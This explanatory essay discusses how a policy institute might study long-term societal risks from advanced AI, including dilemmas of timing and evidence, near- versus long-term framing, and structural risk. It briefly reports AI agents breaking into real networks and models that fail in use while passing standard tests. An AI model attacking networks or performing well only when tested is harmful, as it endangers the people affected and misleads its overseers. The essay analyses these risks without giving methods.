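# Long-term societal risks from advanced AI: what a policy institute would need to study

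## What a policy institute does and why advanced AI is hard to study in time

A policy institute studies public problems and advises governments on what they could do about them. An institute concerned with advanced artificial intelligence would study the lasting damage the technology might do to societies' economies, institutions and capacity to govern themselves. Much of that damage has not happened, and experts disagree about whether it will, so the institute has to give advice on questions that nobody can yet settle.

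The technology at issue is general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. (Governments started that series of scientific reviews after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023.) A model is the trained program, and a system is the model plus whatever developers build around it, such as a chat window or a set of tools. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one thing, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The difference matters for policy because one general-purpose model can write software, summarise case law and answer a patient's questions, so its effects appear in many parts of society at once and no single ministry or regulator sees them all.

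### What the institute produces

Suppose investment firms let AI agents, which are systems that act with limited human oversight, trade in financial markets. A policy institute could do four kinds of work on this. It could measure what is already happening, such as what share of trades the agents place and how similar their orders are. It could forecast the probability of something people can later check, such as agents placing more than half the trades in a given market by 2030. It could draw the evidence together to assess how serious the danger is and how sure anyone can be of that. Finally, it could set out options for government, such as requiring exchanges to halt trading when prices fall too fast, with the likely costs and side effects of each.

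Climate science has the most practice in writing assessments for governments. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) advises scientists who write assessments for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) on what a decision-maker needs to know, including how large the damage would be, whether anyone could reverse it, who would bear it, and how far the answer rests on assumptions about society. Where no one can give a probability, the assessment should offer another way to compare the danger with the dangers of acting differently. The guidance also separates confidence about direction from confidence about size. Scientists may be highly confident that further warming will increase a risk but only moderately confident about how much. Claims about AI and society are often also more certain in direction than in size, and an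 assessment that gave one confidence level for both would sound too sure or too timid.

Some institutions do not offer all four products. Bengio and colleagues offer only assessment and make no policy recommendations. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of what is now the AI Security Institute, assigns the institute to test advanced systems, do safety research and share what it learns. The institute is not a regulator and does not declare any system safe, and the paper acknowledges that evaluations alone are not sufficient.

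One reason is what Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap, the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and what happens in use. They cite an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. A better test might close some of that gap, but it would not show how many people will come to rely on such a model, or how their doctors and employers will respond. The British institute planned to study some effects of this kind, partly from usage data and incident reports after release, so testing models and studying society overlap.

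An institute is easier to distinguish from a campaign group. A campaign group starts from the outcome it wants and looks for evidence to support it. An institute may end up backing the same measure, but it has to publish any findings that weaken its earlier advice and fairly describe the options it doesn't favor.

### Harm, risk and the three parts of risk

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, but it does not define harm. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021), a legal scholar at KU Leuven, follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in treating harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. An interest is anything in which a person or group has a stake, such as health, income or a fair trial.

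For a policy institute, it is more useful to define harm as a setback to an interest, whether or not anyone is to blame. Adding the word "wrongful" suits a court better, because a court needs someone to hold responsible. If a thousand firms each obey the law but their trading agents together bring down a market, savers still lose their money. The National Board of Trade Sweden's *Collective Societal Risks*, by the trade policy adviser Heidi Lund, describes a wider class of such cases, in which lawful AI systems that rank, recommend and nudge can change behaviour and markets over time without any legal breach for a regulator to act on.

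Multiplying probability by severity sometimes works as a measure of risk, but it can make very different risks look equal. A one-in-ten chance each year of losing £1 billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £100 billion both average £100 million a year. Few finance ministers would treat them alike, since a country can absorb the smaller loss every decade but might not recover from the larger one. The IPCC defines risk more loosely, as "the potential for adverse consequences". Reisinger and colleagues do not require a number, provided that authors convey the nature and degree of the uncertainty. They also caution against using the word for everything. For example, leaving the house can always end badly, but on most days nobody would call it a risk that needs managing.

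The same guidance divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The European adaptation portal Climate-ADAPT illustrates these with drought. The hazard is how often droughts occur and how severe they are, the exposure is the farmland in the affected area, and the vulnerability depends on whether the crops resist drought and the fields are irrigated.

Trading agents fit the same scheme. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed AI and financial stability in *Agents of change*, a June speech to central bankers. The Next Web (2026) reported her concern that agents with similar training on similar data could react to a shock in the same way at the same time, before any human could intervene. The hazard is the synchronised selling that would result. The exposure is everything that depends on the markets where the agents trade, including pensions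 and companies that need to borrow. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* describes how correlated positions can amplify shocks and so affect the supply and price of funding. Vulnerability is how badly a given shock hurts those exposed to it. It rises when funds trade with borrowed money and falls when someone has the authority and the means to stop the selling. On that last point, Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes Breeden as saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

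Hazard, exposure and vulnerability can each change while the others stay the same. More pension money in the same market raises the exposure even if the agents stay the same. Automatic trading halts lower the vulnerability, so the overall risk could fall even as the number of agents grows. Reisinger and colleagues warn that a study that holds one part fixed may get even the direction of change wrong, and they ask authors to state such assumptions. The warning applies to much research on AI, because tests of what a model can do mainly provide evidence about the hazard.

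The Bank is still examining the possibility Breeden described. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the Bank was running scenario analysis and simulations of herding in April, and it rejected the view of Parliament's Treasury Committee that its approach to AI amounted to "wait-and-see". The Bank and the committee were arguing over how much to do about a crash that had been modelled but had not happened.

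### What makes a risk societal

Suppose the crash came and funds sold, prices fell, and lenders demanded more collateral. A manufacturer that has never used an AI agent might then be unable to renew its credit and have to lay off staff. The damage would have spread through institutions to people with no connection to the technology. A risk is societal when harm can spread in this way, or when it can damage something a society holds in common, such as honest elections or trusted courts.

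Smuha clarifies the second half of that definition with the example of a biased facial recognition system. Each person the system wrongly singles out suffers individual harm, and the sum of these harms is collective harm. Smuha argues that the system also causes a separate societal harm, because everyone, including people it never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally. A sceptic could answer that this is just a very widely shared individual interest. Even so, an authority that only added up complaints from victims would miss this harm.

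Complaints are a poor guide for other reasons too. Smuha notes that people often do not know that a system has affected them, or find the loss too small to justify a lawsuit. The harm tends to appear long after the system was used, and to come from repetition across many organisations rather than from a single act. An inspector who tested each trading agent separately might pass every one, because the danger comes from how they behave together. This danger can exist even if the firms use different suppliers. Bengio and colleagues point out that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application built on it. They add that models from different developers also seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses.

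If no victim is likely to bring a case, someone else has to look for the harm. Smuha proposes a public monitoring body modeled on the European Environment Agency, which gathers independent information on the state of the environment for policymakers and the public. She acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because a decline in the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. A monitoring body would first have to break a concept like the rule of law down into things it can count.

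The term "societal risk" avoids confusion between two nearly opposite meanings of "systemic risk". Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean risks that arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures, rather than directly from what the systems can do. The European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

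### The evidence dilemma and the Collingridge dilemma

Societal harms appear late, while AI systems improve from month to month. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early on weak evidence may adopt ineffective or harmful measures that can become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Regulating early and waiting both have drawbacks. Some governments based developers' duties on whether the computing power used to train a model passed a threshold. Developers then found that models perform much better when they use more computing power while answering, which may leave capable systems below the threshold. But evidence does not automatically accumulate while governments wait. Researchers cannot reliably explain why a model produces a given output, companies keep much of what they know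 about their models private, and a new generation of systems may arrive before anyone has finished studying the last.

Collingridge (1980) described a similar problem in *The social control of technology*. He argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, and that by the time those effects are plain, the technology is often too much a part of economic and social life to control easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains why. A young technology keeps changing, and its effects show only as people deploy it on a large scale and adjust their behaviour to it. By then, firms and users have an interest in keeping it and will resist controls.

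If this were a law, all regulation would be futile, but the article rejects that reading on the historical record. Collingridge regarded civil nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma, whereas the article counts it as a success. It compares the toll of Chernobyl, the worst accident, at about 35 early deaths and some 4,000 projected cancer deaths, with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power in 2010 alone. Control was possible because there were few plants, competent organisations ran them, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. With cars, regulators let millions of dirty vehicles onto the road and cleaned them up afterwards. The article adds that catching up late counts as success only where the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. Collingridge's own wording was milder than the law that others made of it. *Technology and Control under (Moral)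 Uncertainty* quotes his book as calling control "difficult, and not rarely impossible".

General-purpose AI looks more like the article's hard cases, which include diffuse and loosely defined technologies and risks that depend heavily on how people and politics respond. Some of it can no longer be recalled, because anyone can keep a copy of a model once its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Models that run only on their developers' computers are easier to control, since a handful of companies can change or withdraw them, although doing so would disrupt every business that relies on them. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* suggests studying effects 5 to 15 years ahead, which are close enough to follow from present trends but distant enough not to be entrenched yet. Rapid progress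 in AI would shorten that period.

Both dilemmas begin with early ignorance, but the danger of waiting differs. In the evidence dilemma, society may suffer harm while it waits for proof, whereas in Collingridge's it loses the power to change course. Suppose that by 2035 regulators have complete records showing that trading agents caused a crash, but the banks have long since dismissed their human traders and rebuilt their lending around the agents. Changing course would be very hard despite the proof. Now suppose instead that the law lets a regulator suspend the agents on any day, and that firms keep staff who could take over. Changing course would be easy, but the regulator would still have to decide on thin evidence whether to do it.

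More research helps with proof, but by itself it does little to keep a technology possible to change. That depends on contracts, staffing, law and system design. An institute that only gathered evidence could therefore produce good research too late for it to be useful.

The institute first has to separate the harms that come from AI systems already in use from those that would need more capable ones. It has to ask whether effects on whole societies need their own research programme, or whether economists, political scientists and security agencies already cover them. It also has to work out how lasting harm could come about, step by step, what it can measure now, how well anyone can forecast what AI systems will be able to do, and how to estimate harms that have never occurred. It needs to know what it can responsibly tell a government that has to decide before these questions are answered.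 Finally, there is the question of who should choose its research questions and pay for its work if it needs access to companies' systems and has to stay independent of both the companies and the governments it advises.

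## Telling near-term harms from the risks of more advanced systems

A near-term harm is damage that AI systems already in use are causing or are about to cause, such as a lender's software turning down too many applicants from one ethnic group. A long-term societal risk is possible lasting damage to a society's institutions, economy or self-government that arises or grows as AI becomes more capable. For example, AI might do so much of a country's work that its government can ignore its citizens. Many cases are harder to classify than these two, partly because researchers have used "near-term" and "long-term" to mean several different things.

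### How researchers came to use two labels

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) traces the split to the early days of AI, when researchers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon think at a human level. After those predictions failed, most of the field turned to narrow systems, and many researchers feared that discussing more ambitious ones would hurt their reputations. Some interest in AI's long-term future remained. In 2008–09 an American AI society convened a panel on the subject, one of the early projects that *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) mentions. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject wide attention, along with a backlash.

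Baum called the two camps futurists, who want attention to go to AI that could radically transform the world, and presentists, who want it to go to systems that exist or soon will. Some futurists hope to build a machine with general intelligence. Others argue on ethical grounds that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there may be far more of them. Presentists prefer systems they can build and test, and they find that politicians pay more attention to problems people already have. Baum found it ironic that the belief in equality that leads people to object to racial bias in sentencing also leads some futurists to set such cases aside for the sake of later generations.

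A year earlier, Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* had defined short-term and long-term issues in terms that other researchers later quoted. Short-term issues are those society is grappling with today, such as liability for driverless cars. Long-term issues arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is much more advanced, and have very long-lasting consequences. Brundage warned that the distinction was "not very solid", because advanced AI might come sooner than many people expected and the worst economic effects might come later than the safety problems.

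*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) separates the two kinds of concern partly by how certain they are. It contrasts immediate or imminent challenges, such as privacy, with less certain longer-term concerns, such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. The paper argues that it is a mistake to treat the two as disconnected, because policies and collaborations that begin now could affect what happens much later. People working on today's problems could also use the forecasting and contingency planning of those focused on the long term.

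The camps are still divided, though they are now often called "AI ethics" and "AI safety", as in *Measuring the Machine* (2026). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of the two literatures and found words for catastrophic risks and for backdoor attacks on models only in the safety papers. Labour conditions and the environment came up much more in the ethics papers. Some of the hostility comes from the charge that concern about remote dangers takes money and talent away from work on present harms, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls the distraction argument.

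### The four dimensions inside the two labels

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) compared definitions like these and found that they mixed four dimensions, all of them matters of degree. Capabilities concerns whether the AI is today's or much more advanced. Impacts concerns whether the effects on society are immediate or much further in the future. Certainty concerns how well anyone understands the issue, and extremity concerns how large the effects could be.

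Brundage defined the short term by when society faces an issue and the long term by how advanced the AI is, so an issue can fit both definitions. Automated surveillance fits both because society already faces it and better AI could make it far more intrusive.

Capabilities and impacts both concern time. Certainty and extremity are closer to reasons for choosing a topic, and they tend to lead people to different topics, since the problems people understand best are seldom the most extreme. The AI researcher Andrew Ng appealed to certainty when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, appealed to extremity when it said it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this tension between certainty and extremity may be a central cause of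 the divide.

The divide between near-term and long-term concerns about AI seems to reflect disagreements about both values and facts. People differ over whether they owe more to those alive today than to future generations, whether the worst off should come first, how fast AI will improve, and whether anyone can usefully prepare for systems that do not exist yet. Two researchers may work on the same present-day problem for different reasons. One may think advanced AI is too remote to study, while the other expects it soon but thinks today's injustices are just as serious.

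Prunkl and Whittlestone illustrate the resulting confusion with a 2016 dispute. Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni responded with a survey of experts. Dafoe and Russell (2016) defended Bostrom in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, where they argued that the survey asked only when superintelligence would arrive. Among respondents, 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called this beyond the foreseeable horizon and inferred that the experts did not see a threat.

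Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni, unlike Bostrom in his own survey, had not asked the experts about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was still worried. Bostrom suspected that earlier surveys gave too little weight to late arrival dates, and he wrote in his book that its argument does not depend on an imminent breakthrough. Etzioni had collected evidence about when a capability would arrive, while Bostrom's claim was about how extreme the consequences could be and how early people should start work on them.

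The date still matters somewhat. If superhuman AI is a century away, anyone preparing for it now may study the wrong kind of machine, and the money might do more good elsewhere. But that is an argument about whether early work helps, and Etzioni needed it to get from his survey to his conclusion. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two really disagreed about how important and tractable the work is today. If the two had argued about that, they could have discussed which precautions take decades to develop and which can wait.

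### Five questions on the four dimensions

The table shows where five questions that an institute might receive fall on the four dimensions, and the label each would usually get. The placements are judgements, and an economist might well place the question in the second row differently.

| Question | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased credit scoring | Present systems | Refusals now; effects on family wealth could last decades | High for the refusals, low for the later effects | Moderate for each person, but many people | Near-term |
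| Fewer entry-level jobs | Present systems, more so with better ones | Begins now; could leave too few experienced staff in 10 or 20 years | Disputed | Moderate to large | Near-term |
| AI agents attacking real networks | Present agents, more so with better ones | Immediate; lasting if an attack destroys something vital | High that attacks happen, low for the worst case | Small to very large | Near-term |
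| A state that no longer depends on its workers' taxes | Much more advanced systems | Probably years away; could last generations | Low | Very large | Long-term |
| AI that designs its successors | More advanced systems, though present ones help with the work | Could begin soon; later effects unknown | Low | Possibly extreme | Long-term |

The third question is no longer speculative, because AI agents broke into real networks in 2026. But those break-ins do not show how much damage a later attack could do. The fourth question arises because governments that need taxes from their citizens have a reason to keep those citizens educated, employed and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if AI systems produced most of the income and a few companies paid most of the tax.

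With only two labels, the first three questions go to people who study present harms and the last two to people who study advanced AI, so nobody is assigned the decades-long effects in the first two rows. In the credit score example, a family that cannot get a mortgage builds up no equity, so the children have less to borrow against. A lender may then train its next model on their thinner financial records. A regulator who checks each year's refusals would catch the bias, but might never look at its effect on a neighbourhood over twenty years. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that researchers may neglect such questions if they do not separate how advanced the AI is from how far ahead its effects reach. They ask how injustices from current systems could become irreversible, and how data-hungry applications are changing what people expect to keep private.

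Brundage was more doubtful and wrote that most policy decisions about near-term narrow systems were unlikely to have extremely long-lasting implications in themselves. Part of the disagreement may be over what "long-lasting" means. Someone who thinks in centuries can reasonably doubt that a flawed credit model will matter for that long, but a government has to care about damage that lasts thirty years.

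Present systems can also stay in use for a long time. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) gives the example of the B-52H bomber, which was built in the 1960s and which the United States plans to keep in service through the 2050s. Algorithms installed in it today might still be running then, much as some American nuclear weapon systems still used 1970s floppy disks in 2016.

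Labelling a risk "near-term" or "long-term" can affect how much attention governments give it. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examined 35 speeches, press releases and statements from African governments and the African Union, together with national AI strategies. Where these documents discussed risk, they focused overwhelmingly on what the paper calls proximate concerns, such as disinformation, privacy and bias. They said little about what it calls structural concerns, including concentrated power and dependence on foreign technology. (The paper also counts AI systems with misaligned goals as a structural concern. The term usually has a narrower meaning, covering risks that come from how AI changes incentives, power and institutions rather than from a single accident or misuse.) Yet Iluobe and Selvan argue that technological dependence is already building up.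 A ministry that treats it as a long-term risk may postpone dealing with it while signing the contracts that create it.

The fifth row has the opposite problem. Its label, "long-term", describes only how advanced the AI would be, but it suggests that there is plenty of time. Baum pointed out that AI with human-level general intelligence could arrive fairly soon if the earliest estimates in surveys of AI researchers were right. An institute that read "long-term" as a date might not begin work on the fifth question until it had become urgent.

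### The medium term, and what shorter forecasts do to it

Several researchers proposed a third label to fill the gap between the two. Parson, Re and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, observed that AI products were mostly used in decisions that a person or organisation already made, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a bank's loan, because those were the products companies could sell at the time. They proposed that in the medium term AI would work on a larger scale and might, for instance, coordinate production across many companies, as markets do now. People would still largely control it, unlike in scenarios where AI pursues its own ends.

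In a 2020 article, Baum hypothesized that some intermediate period matters to both presentists and futurists. One of his examples is autonomous weapons. He judged that the AI of the time could not reliably tell combatants from civilians but that medium-term AI might, which gives presentists who care about armed conflict a reason to look ahead. Baum found support for the hypothesis in some areas and no clear answer in others. He also allowed that the medium term could be a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and too unimportant for futurists.

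Other writers defined the period in years. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested looking 5 to 10 years ahead, and a University of Cambridge article proposed 5 to 15. The article's reason for looking ahead was that people who study only current applications tend to react to scandals. For example, algorithmic bias became a prominent concern after journalists exposed racial bias in parole ratings from software that courts were already using.

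Any such band moves with the calendar. The years Prunkl and Whittlestone had in mind, counted from 2020, began in 2025. A more serious problem would arise if forecasters came to expect human-level AI sooner, say in four years. Baum's long term begins when such AI arrives, so his medium term would end before a band starting at five years began. The band also rests on the assumption that present trends are a fair guide to the next decade, and they might be a poor guide to a world in which machines could do most jobs.

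A horizon of 5 to 15 years suits the study of AI's impacts better than the study of its capabilities, because societies often change more slowly than the technology does. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while the share was probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A tax office could take ten years to reorganise around a system that took one year to build. An institute could therefore study what happens to tax offices over that horizon even if it had no confidence in any description of AI in 2036.

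If a law takes four years to go from proposal to enforcement, the institute has to look at least four years ahead, however fast AI advances. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. The institute could check each proposal against all three possibilities. For example, a rule on trading agents that came into force in 2031 might be well timed if progress slowed but far too late if it accelerated.

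### How the International AI Safety Report changed its scope

Bengio and colleagues solved the same sorting problem without using dates. The 2026 edition of their report covers "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Some are already materialising, with documented harms, and others are more uncertain but could be severe. The risk chapters therefore cover scams and fake intimate images, which already have victims, as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons, unreliable systems, labour markets, human autonomy and loss of control over AI systems.

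The 2025 edition also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, among other issues. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and because other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel on AI, cover the broader concerns.

Unlike the old labels, the new scope doesn't require a risk to be distant to count as a risk of advanced AI, so it can include the second and third rows of the table as well as the fifth. But it excludes biased credit scoring and the gradual change in what people expect to keep private. These are close to the two examples that Prunkl and Whittlestone gave of lasting effects of present systems. (Prunkl was one of the two lead writers of the 2026 edition.) Leaving them out is reasonable for a report of limited length if someone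 else follows them over decades. An institute that studies lasting damage would have to check that someone does before adopting the same scope.

### A working test

An institute with more candidate topics than staff could ask four questions about each of them.

1. Does the harm grow as AI becomes more capable? Researchers can sometimes check this by giving older and newer models the same task. If newer models treat the same loan applications more fairly, better technology may reduce the problem. If newer agents break into more test networks, it is getting worse.
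2. Can anyone reverse it, and if so, how long would that take and who would have to agree?
3. How many people would it reach, including those who never use the system?
4. How much warning would there be? What matters is the time between the first clear sign and serious damage, compared with the time a response needs. If the sign comes 18 months ahead and the necessary law takes three years, someone has to start on the law 18 months before there is any sign.

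Existing authorities can usually deal with a harm if it does not grow as systems become more capable and a court or regulator can remedy it. If a harm is hard to reverse, the institute should keep it on its list even if it does not grow with capability. Otherwise the institute would again overlook the lasting effects of present systems.

The test can lead to working on risks in a different order than ranking them by how extreme they are. As AI systems became more capable, a state could depend less on its workers' taxes. This would affect everyone and be very hard to undo, because citizens would have lost much of their power to demand a change. Yet it would probably happen slowly, and finance ministries publish figures every year that show who pays the tax. Monitoring those figures takes little effort and may be enough for now. Attacks by AI agents might do less damage in total, but they could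 come with hardly any warning, so defenders would have to prepare in advance.

Some answers will be unclear. A more capable credit model may predict repayment more accurately but also become better at inferring ethnicity from an address, so the harm could shrink in one respect and grow in another. The harm may also grow because more lenders use the model. Entry-level hiring could fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and economists would then have to separate the causes before anyone could answer the first question.

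The second question can be ambiguous about whether the system or its harm would be reversed. A bank can withdraw a scoring model in an afternoon, but it cannot give back the ten years in which a family might have owned a house. Reversal can also be technically simple but politically infeasible, as in Collingridge's dilemma.

It may be that nobody knows how much warning there would be for AI that designs its successors. The first signs could appear inside a company that has no duty to report them. Ng might say this uncertainty is a reason to work on something else, while Bostrom might say it is a reason to start early. The institute should record the amount of warning as unknown, since entering "no warning" or "plenty of warning" would settle that dispute by assumption.

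Counting the people affected does not settle how to compare near-term harms with the risks of more advanced systems. A thousand families refused a loan this year and a small chance of harm to millions in 2045 are both legitimate concerns, and choosing between them depends partly on what a society owes to people who are not yet born. The institute can explain that choice but has no special authority to make it.

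Finally, the test covers one topic at a time. Unfair lending, fewer entry-level jobs and repeated cyberattacks might each look manageable, but together they could weaken a society until a further shock caused an irreversible collapse. This danger is known as accumulative risk. The institute would therefore also need to ask the four questions about combinations of harms that fall on the same people or institutions.

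## Whether society-wide effects need a research programme of their own

Existing bodies already do much of the research on AI's effects. Security institutes test models, economists track wages, and central banks simulate market crashes. Anyone who proposes a further programme has to show that these bodies would miss something important even if they had more money and a broader brief. The four main arguments that they would are that some effects arise only when AI systems, people and institutions interact, that institutions take years to adapt, that some changes are hard to undo, and that nobody has much incentive to study these effects.

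### Effects that arise only in combination

In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. According to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. Better vision software would not have removed the pressure on those engineers. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

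People who study AI risk often divide it into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. They propose a third category, structural risk, which draws attention to incentives, power and institutions. If the danger would have been about the same had one person involved behaved better, the cause is probably structural. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

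A technology can contribute to a disaster even when it works as intended. Before 1914, Europe's interlocking railway timetables meant that an army had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a world war, though others dispute it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a possible modern equivalent in nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country track another's missile submarines, the second country might feel pressure to attack first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. They say it is not yet clear how plausible this is.

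Tests of a model cannot detect society-wide effects by themselves. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers, using misinformation as an example. At the capability layer, researchers measure how often a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is using the system and whether the application labels its output clearly. At the systemic impact layer, they study whether trust in shared media is falling, which depends partly on whether a country has institutions that check facts. The same model could therefore do much more damage in one country than in another. Some harms are also too small to detect in any single user but become visible across a population.

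Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by October 2023. Most assessed capabilities, and few covered human interaction or systemic impact. The count is three years old. It also excluded research that had not been applied to a generative AI system, such as a study of how newspapers lose readers' trust. It is therefore better evidence of gaps in AI safety testing than of gaps in social science.

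One objection is that "structural risk" is too vague to organise research around. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that expands on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea, warns that the category has vague boundaries if it means risks in which structural causes are especially important. The Uber crash shows the difficulty, since particular engineers did switch off the brake. This need not stop researchers, who can study the engineers' decision and the pressure on them together. It would be more of a problem in an institute's founding charter, because a mandate to study "structural risk" could justify almost any project. The mandate should list questions instead.

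A stronger objection is that existing bodies can take on this work, as Britain's AI Security Institute has begun to do. It launched a grants programme for what it calls systemic AI safety, which extends the study of individual models to their use in settings such as schools, hospitals and finance. The institute's other teams test how much a model could help with a cyberattack, while the new programme covers how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to one. The programme is also open to work on labour markets, misinformation and how AI agents affect one another.

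Someone should study the society-wide effects that arise when AI systems interact, but existing bodies could do much of this research with a wider remit. A central bank, for example, is better placed than a new institute to study how trading agents behave together, though it is less suited to studying a fault in one widely used model that disrupts hospitals, courts and banks in the same week.

### Slow institutions and the normal-technology view

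Courts and tax offices change through laws, budgets and training, which all take time, and international agreements can take longer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that countries would have to agree on what the problem is and what limits to set, then find ways to monitor compliance and punish violations. They recommend starting in a period of relative calm, so that governments don't have to work out how to negotiate in the middle of a crisis.

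But if institutions are slow to change, they may also be slow to adopt AI, which would give society more time. This idea is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, developing products, deciding to adopt those products, and the wider diffusion that changes how organisations work. Each stage has its own speed limits, so rapid progress in the laboratory need not produce equally rapid change in society.

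Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained much only after they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor found a similar delay when they examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, to make decisions about them. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

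Safety is a major reason for this caution. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The survey is now two years old, but the distinction between how many people use AI and how much they use it still matters.

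Prospect magazine gives radiology as another example. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, a prediction he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has 55 per cent more radiologists than when Hinton made the prediction.

The strongest form of the view challenges anyone who studies long-term effects. According to the legal review site Jotwell, it implies that even if superintelligence one day becomes dangerous, anything people do now to prepare will turn out to have been misdirected. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution. People then could usefully have thought about how to prepare for an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity would have been futile.

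In September 2025, in a guide to the essay published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described the world of 2026. They call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but his predictions about society were mostly wrong even about the direction of change, as he has conceded. AI companions took most observers by surprise, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not materialised when they wrote. They think nobody can say what AI's social effects will be in three to five years, even if people had only the systems available then. An institute that offered confident descriptions of society in 2040 would have no good answer to this argument.

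The first of two main replies is that some dangers do not depend on organisations, which are slow to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a response to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which asked whether AI is normal. By their account, Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They reply that they had always treated misuse separately, and agree that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". How much damage attackers do depends on whether a new capability helps them more than it helps defenders, and on how well society has prepared. They write that AI could upset that balance for a time and put schools, hospitals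 and power grids at real risk.

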